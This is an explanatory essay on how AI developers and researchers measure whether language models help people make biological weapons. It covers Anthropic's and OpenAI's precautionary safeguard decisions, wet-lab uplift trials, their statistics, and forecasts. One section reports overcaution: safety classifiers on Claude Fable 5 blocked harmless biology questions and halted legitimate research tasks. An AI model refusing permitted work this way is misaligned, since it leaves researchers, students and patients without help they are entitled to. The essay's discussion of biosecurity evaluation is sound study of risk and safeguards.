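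Anthropic first applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after the testimony. The protections include stronger security against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and might later remove them. The test results for Opus 4 were only part of the reason for applying them, because Anthropic had decided to protect its next top model after seeing the previous one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, improve on related tests.

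The best-known of those results came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% (± 13), the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (± 11), and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% (± 13). Anthropic calculated the uplift as 1.70-fold for Sonnet 4 and 2.53-fold for Opus 4. Every participant made at least one critical error.

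Anthropic had decided that uplift of up to 2.8-fold would keep the risk acceptable and that fivefold uplift would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the danger. This seems right given how imprecise the trial was. An uplift of 2.8 corresponds to a score of 70%, well within Opus 4's range of 63 ± 13%. Uncertainty about the control group's score matters even more, because a score of 63% means an uplift of about 1.7 if the control group's true score was 38%, the top of its range, and more than five if it was 12%, the bottom.

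The upper threshold was less sensible because it implies the 125% score that Ho and Berg questioned. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, has the same problem if it means a gain of 80 percentage points, which would require a score of 105%.

Other tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results. Deloitte's specialists found that it substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, but also that it made errors that would have stopped many attackers. On one long virology task, its best score in five attempts was 0.83, just above the 0.80 threshold for counting the result as evidence of danger. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the threshold of 27 and one fewer than earlier Claude models. On this evidence, a developer could have released Opus 4 with ordinary safeguards if it required proof of danger before strengthening them,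 but not if it required proof that the model was safe.

In June 2025, Ho and Berg of Epoch AI reviewed eight developers' biological tests and concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that chatbots let amateurs make weapons. They still judged Anthropic's ASL-3 decision largely justified, because the tests made the danger plausible and nobody could rule it out. Their criticism of the tests was partly about secrecy. Anthropic did not publish its grading rubric, for instance, so readers could not tell what a score of 63% meant. Some secrecy is justified because details could help attackers, but Ho and Berg thought developers also withheld harmless information, such as the range of possible scores.

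Most other developers published less. Ho and Berg found no sign that xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had released any information on such tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with such a trial, although OpenAI and Meta had run trials on earlier models.

Anthropic defended its decision in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025). It called the written-plan trial an imperfect proxy for a real attempt and reported that a laboratory pilot with eight people had found no uplift. It also acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

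### OpenAI's change of approach

OpenAI reached a similar position, although its 2024 study of GPT-4 had found no statistically significant uplift. In June 2025 it announced new safeguards in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025). Jackson (2025) reported in *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons* that the company expected its coming models to reach "High" capability in biology, which OpenAI defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

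OpenAI first treated a model this way in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI said in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition and was taking a precautionary approach. It seems to have lowered the standard of proof it required before acting, and did not claim to have found the effect that its 2024 study had missed.

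OpenAI's public explanation was less careful, because it did not address what most sceptics propose. According to BABL AI's *OpenAI Unveils New Safeguards as AI Nears ‘High’ Capability Threshold in Biology* (2025), OpenAI did not think it acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards. Most sceptics want to wait only for a laboratory trial, which takes much less time than waiting for an attack and harms nobody.

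### Known and novel weapons in 2026

Anthropic now uses separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model crosses that threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

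Anthropic has largely stopped trying to settle whether its models have crossed the CB-1 threshold. In February 2026 it wrote that it applied ASL-3 safeguards to every model at least as capable overall as Opus 4, and reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models whose status was unclear. It had therefore not repeated the written-plan trial for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time. That model scored 48.3% on VCT, more than twice the expert average, but Anthropic still had "significant uncertainty" about the real risk. It did not know how skilled attackers would be or how much tacit knowledge matters, and it could test models only on safer substitutes for the real tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic was treating Claude Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model but still called this conservative, because it could not be fully confident that any model had crossed the threshold.

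It has become harder to judge whether AI could significantly help with novel weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version of its top model, it found that the model was below CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

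For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied heavily on expert opinion. Specialists developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and no expert gave it a 4. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. The experts also found that some of the model's numbers were guesses, and that it made errors that users without the right background tended to miss.

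In a defensive exercise, teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. There were only five teams, but this is some evidence that the model can make up for missing expertise, which is what CB-2 is about.

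Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 card agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but objected that the decision depended on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts. They also criticised Anthropic for publishing no independent assessment of its conclusions about chemical and biological risk, even though it had let outsiders examine a near-final version of the model for other dangers. The chemists' ratings support the first objection, because with three raters and scores that far apart, replacing one person could change the overall impression.

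The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz also disagrees with how Anthropic draws the line. Anthropic reworded the CB-2 threshold in May 2026, and he worries that the new version covers only one route to a novel weapon, the replacement of scarce experts (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts that the next model, released in November, was also below the threshold, but asks what result would have put it above. In one exercise, graders estimated that the work teams did with the model would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz doubts that the method will catch a sudden jump in advance if each model is a modest improvement on the last and no number triggers the threshold.

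### Government testers and outside advice

Ho and Berg would trust tests by outsiders more than a developer's own, because a developer that finds a danger has to accept delays and restrictions. Advocates of open models could point to a closed developer's opposite incentive to report danger, since alarming results may lead to rules that burden its open competitors. Independent testing would help with both problems.

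The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, do much of this work. Both test Anthropic's models before release under voluntary arrangements, and CAISI helped red-team Claude Opus 4.6 for the more advanced biological threats, according to Anthropic. Governments also know more than companies about who might attempt an attack. But Ho and Berg note that outside testers often test less frequently than developers, may not get the newest models before release, and sometimes do not name the models they tested.

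AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. AISI also checked the feasibility of such protocols in a laboratory, which addresses one weakness of written tests, that graders may approve a plan that would not work. The laboratory check does not establish that the person who wrote the protocol could carry it out.

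Biosecurity organisations mostly support early action. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued in 2024 that, before releasing a model, developers should test it for the abilities most likely to lead to a pandemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends that other developers do the same, publish their results, seek outside validation and continue monitoring after release.

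### The cost to legitimate biology

Anthropic's experience with Claude Fable 5 in 2026 gives some idea of the drawbacks of precaution. The company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to the less capable Claude Opus 5. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests triggered the block, that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that the overblocking became a running joke.

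In August the company retrained the classifier, which cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that users should now get more answers about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the switch, and Anthropic accepted that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better model might do the most good in these same fields. The overlap between useful and dangerous work is hard to avoid. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against.

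Anthropic defended the original block on the grounds that it would otherwise have had to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. Biologists could still use Opus 5, so they lost only the added capability of Fable 5. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, so the extra restrictions on Fable 5 mainly guard against help beyond what Opus 5 can give.

Exemptions reduce the burden on some researchers. In February 2026, one large life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had one each. These figures exclude Anthropic's service for US government staff with security clearances. Large institutions can pass the vetting for exemptions more easily than small laboratories or students.

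The protection has also been less complete than planned. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Because of gaps like this, safeguards remove less of the risk without easing the burden on researchers whose work they block.

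## What laboratory trials have found and what they can settle

There have been very few wet-lab trials, and only one had more than ten participants.

### Two pilots

In the first trial, an eight-person pilot in 2024, Anthropic found no uplift. Some participants had Claude, while the rest had only the internet. Both groups did surprisingly well, and it is hard to detect uplift if the control group succeeds at nearly everything. Anthropic thought the result suggested that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many people believe, but acknowledged that the procedures were fairly basic.

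*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports the second trial, held at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a common type of task that takes about three days. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the AI users finished and one of the others did. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still appear about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four of the AI users and three of the others had finished. Staff helped people who got stuck, so the trial provides little evidence about how novices would do alone.

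Romero-Severson and colleagues found it more useful to watch how the AI went wrong. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. They concluded that researchers running such trials should focus more on how AI helps or misleads people and less on statistical significance.

### Active Site's trial

The large trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological fields. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet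 and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. For safety, Active Site used harmless stand-ins and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. The scientists who assessed the results did not know which participants had used AI.

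Active Site had decided in advance that its main measure would be whether participants completed three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants who used AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 who did not.

| Task | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
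| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The clearest sign of uplift was in cell culture, which AI users completed about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was larger and significant (80% against 63%, p = 0.025). But Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used in its 2024 study, would have required p below 0.0125.

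AI users also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher among AI users. Anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so a lead at the start tends to persist, which makes this weaker evidence than the count suggests. Under a statistical model that accounted for how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

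### What the null result rules out

The trial proved too small. Based on pilot simulations, Active Site had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. For instance, it assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at molecular cloning, but only 18% did.

The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is:

*n* = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

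Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true success rates without and with AI. The 1.645 comes from a one-sided 5% test (one that looks only for improvement), and the 0.842 from requiring an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. If AI doubled the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need about 250 people per group to detect it. For a trial with 77 people per group to have the same 80% chance, AI would have to roughly triple the rate, to about 20%.

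Hong and colleagues' own calculation supports this. If AI doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be significant.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half, so the null result does not show that uplift was zero.

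The trial gives a better estimate of how often novices with AI succeed than of how much of that success is due to AI. Four of the 77 novices in the AI group succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the group's success rate. If a quarter of such novices could do all three tasks in eight weeks with the AI of mid-2025, more than four would almost certainly have succeeded in the trial.

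To estimate uplift more precisely, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model, assuming that AI's effects on different tasks are probably similar but not identical. They estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For completing the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). AI users did slightly worse on this measure, but the estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the tasks where they did better.

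Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it deserves somewhat less trust than the main result, although other versions of the model gave similar overall estimates. AI seems most likely to have helped a little, and a gain of more than about two and a half times looks unlikely. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues' novices, who used AI from the same period, had 4.16 times the odds of success on written and computer-based tasks.

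### Whether hands or advice failed

People who emphasise tacit knowledge can read the trial as support, since users failed despite the models' extensive knowledge, but this assumes the advice was good. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND checked that assumption for molecular cloning by reviewing participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks.

In this task, participants had to choose suitable DNA and a method before starting bench work, a choice made on a computer that requires no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that this choice was a bigger obstacle than the original records suggested. In those records, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested materials requested the right ones, and only 12 of the 56 (21%) eventually succeeded, which made bench work look like the main obstacle. The reanalysis showed that many of the 56 had requested several options and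 then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used the wrong DNA and another four used the wrong method. Only 29 reached the bench with a choice that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

Better advice probably has a smaller effect than it appears from these numbers, because the 29 may have been more skilled than the rest. Someone who notices a chatbot's mistake may also be more careful at the bench. If the other 31 would have failed even with better advice, the success rate for all 60 would have stayed at 20%. If they would have done as well as the 29, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. Either way, bench work was a serious obstacle, because more than half of the people with a workable choice failed.

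Better advice on cloning would also have had a limited effect on the main result. Only 14 AI users completed virus production, so at most 14 could have completed all three core tasks if nothing else had changed. That is one more than the 13 needed for a significant result.

These figures cover only AI users, so they do not show whether chatbots gave worse guidance than the internet group found by searching. But they show that the trial measured the errors of particular models as well as novices' limited manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and answer badly written questions much better. The second improvement may matter more, because novices often don't know what to ask.

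Other evidence suggests that participants did not get all the help they could have from the models. About 40% of AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask about a culture that is growing poorly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. But people who used the AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it isn't clear that heavier use would have helped.

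### What forecasters expected

The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast for completing the core tasks was 12% with the internet and 27% with AI.

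Virologists, who know the work best, overestimated the novices most. Their median forecasts were 30% and 40%, compared with 8% and 16% among superforecasters. The groups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but it gives some reason to be careful with expert judgement about what novices can do.

Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. After the forecasters learned the trial's result, the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. A modest change seems reasonable, since the trial was imprecise and novices are only one possible cause of an outbreak. The estimates also moved closer together, but this may not be due to the trial alone,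 because the forecasters had seen one another's answers by then.

A large positive result would not have greatly changed the forecasts either. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%.

Forecasters expected 7% of AI users to succeed in an actual repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If they are right and the internet group's success rate stays at 6.6%, a trial of the same size in 2030 would have only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant effect. But these forecasts may be too low, because AI has often improved on benchmarks faster than forecasters expected, and most of the 2026 forecasts came before the evidence that newer models avoid some of the old mistakes.

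### Cost, speed and ethics

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks cost is a smaller obstacle than people assume. The trial cost $1.9 million. He estimates that the benchmark VCT cost about $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. A benchmark is cheap to run again on a new model, but it loses much of its value once models beat the experts. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is also fairly cheap. Even if every cost grew in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 250 people per group would cost about $6 million, a small sum compared with what leading developers spend on a model.

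Staff and time are harder to find. The trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while participants were in the laboratory. The results appeared in February 2026, about six months after the last session. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so it cannot run a trial like this for each release.

Ethical review adds to the delay. An independent ethics board and a biosafety committee had to approve the trial, and an advisory board considered whether publishing the results would be dangerous. The advisory board included one representative from each of two funders: the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which Anthropic helped pay for the trial. Hong and colleagues say funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. Ethics also limits what any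 trial can test, because researchers cannot ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen.

Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every new model still predict anything about laboratory work. This would suit models that stay on a developer's own servers better than open ones. Righetti helped run the trial and considers it very informative, but still wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop.

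Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a similar compromise. They would use large trials to find the exact points where AI helps or misleads people, then turn those points into tests for each new model. The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis comes close to this, since it tested newer models on a decision where the 2025 models had failed, without recruiting anyone. Such a test covers only the advice, so researchers would still need new trials to find out whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory.

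Choosing different tasks could also make trials more sensitive. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can finish without AI, so that any success stands out. This works if AI has a large effect. If nobody succeeded without AI and 20% succeeded with it, about 25 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. It works badly if AI only doubles a very low success rate, a situation Active Site may have faced. Detecting a doubling from 30% to 60% would take only about 30 people per group. Longer trials or somewhat easier tasks might therefore be more informative than adding participants, though easier tasks are less like making a weapon.

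### How the trial differs from a real attempt

The trial may understate how much AI could help a determined attacker. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory and could not study the tasks or use the AI outside those hours. An attacker could spend months on the work and learn to use AI well. Active Site also provided the materials, so the trial did not test whether AI could help someone acquire them or set up a laboratory. The models tested are also now well over a year old.

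Other features of the trial probably made the novices look more capable than they would be alone. They had equipment, a safe workspace and a list of materials that included the right ones. Active Site simplified the cloning task, and its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the virus in the trial is generally considered easier to build than influenza. Nobody had to combine the tasks into one process. The AI also had no safety classifiers, so its users may have received more help than the same companies' customers would.

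These advantages mostly raised success in both groups, and their effect on measured uplift depends on whether uplift is expressed as a ratio or a difference. Suppose AI doubles success in the laboratory from 6.6% to 13.2%, but only one attacker in ten could obtain the materials and equipment. If AI does not help attackers obtain them, overall success rises from 0.66% to 1.32%. The ratio is still two, but the difference falls from 6.6 percentage points to 0.66. If AI does help attackers obtain them, the trial understates the ratio.

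### The missing trials with experts

A low success rate among novices is weak evidence of how much AI would help trained scientists. Experts need less help, so AI might add little. But they may be missing only one or two pieces of knowledge, and they can ask precise questions and recognise a bad answer, which many of the novices could not do. As of May 2026, nobody appeared to have published a wet-lab trial that measured how much AI helps experts.

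Some people think it is more urgent to learn whether AI helps experts than whether it helps novices. Experts will probably be able to use a dangerous ability before novices can, so a developer that waits for evidence of help to novices may notice the problem late. Several past attackers also had scientific training. Some members of Aum Shinrikyo had graduate degrees in science, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

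The argument for studying novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose one American in a million would try to cause a pandemic if able. That would be about 300 people in the general population but, on average, only 0.2 among the roughly 200,000 people with biology doctorates. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to be equally dangerous. This might be true if novices almost never complete the whole process, but novice trials with harmless stand-ins cannot settle whether it is. The calculation also leaves out people in between, such as biology graduates with some laboratory experience, who far outnumber people with doctorates and may need much less help than novices.

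Trials with experts would be harder to run. Experts are expensive to recruit and differ widely in skill, so random assignment can easily produce unequal groups in a small trial. Each expert could instead do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of the experts using AI first. Comparing each person with themselves removes most of the variation in skill, though finding two equally difficult tasks is not easy. Deciding what counts as success when a team is designing something new is even harder, and such work needs closer oversight because the results could be dangerous. Righetti thinks researchers can solve these problems, but wants them to start pilot studies now because the methods will take several attempts to get right.
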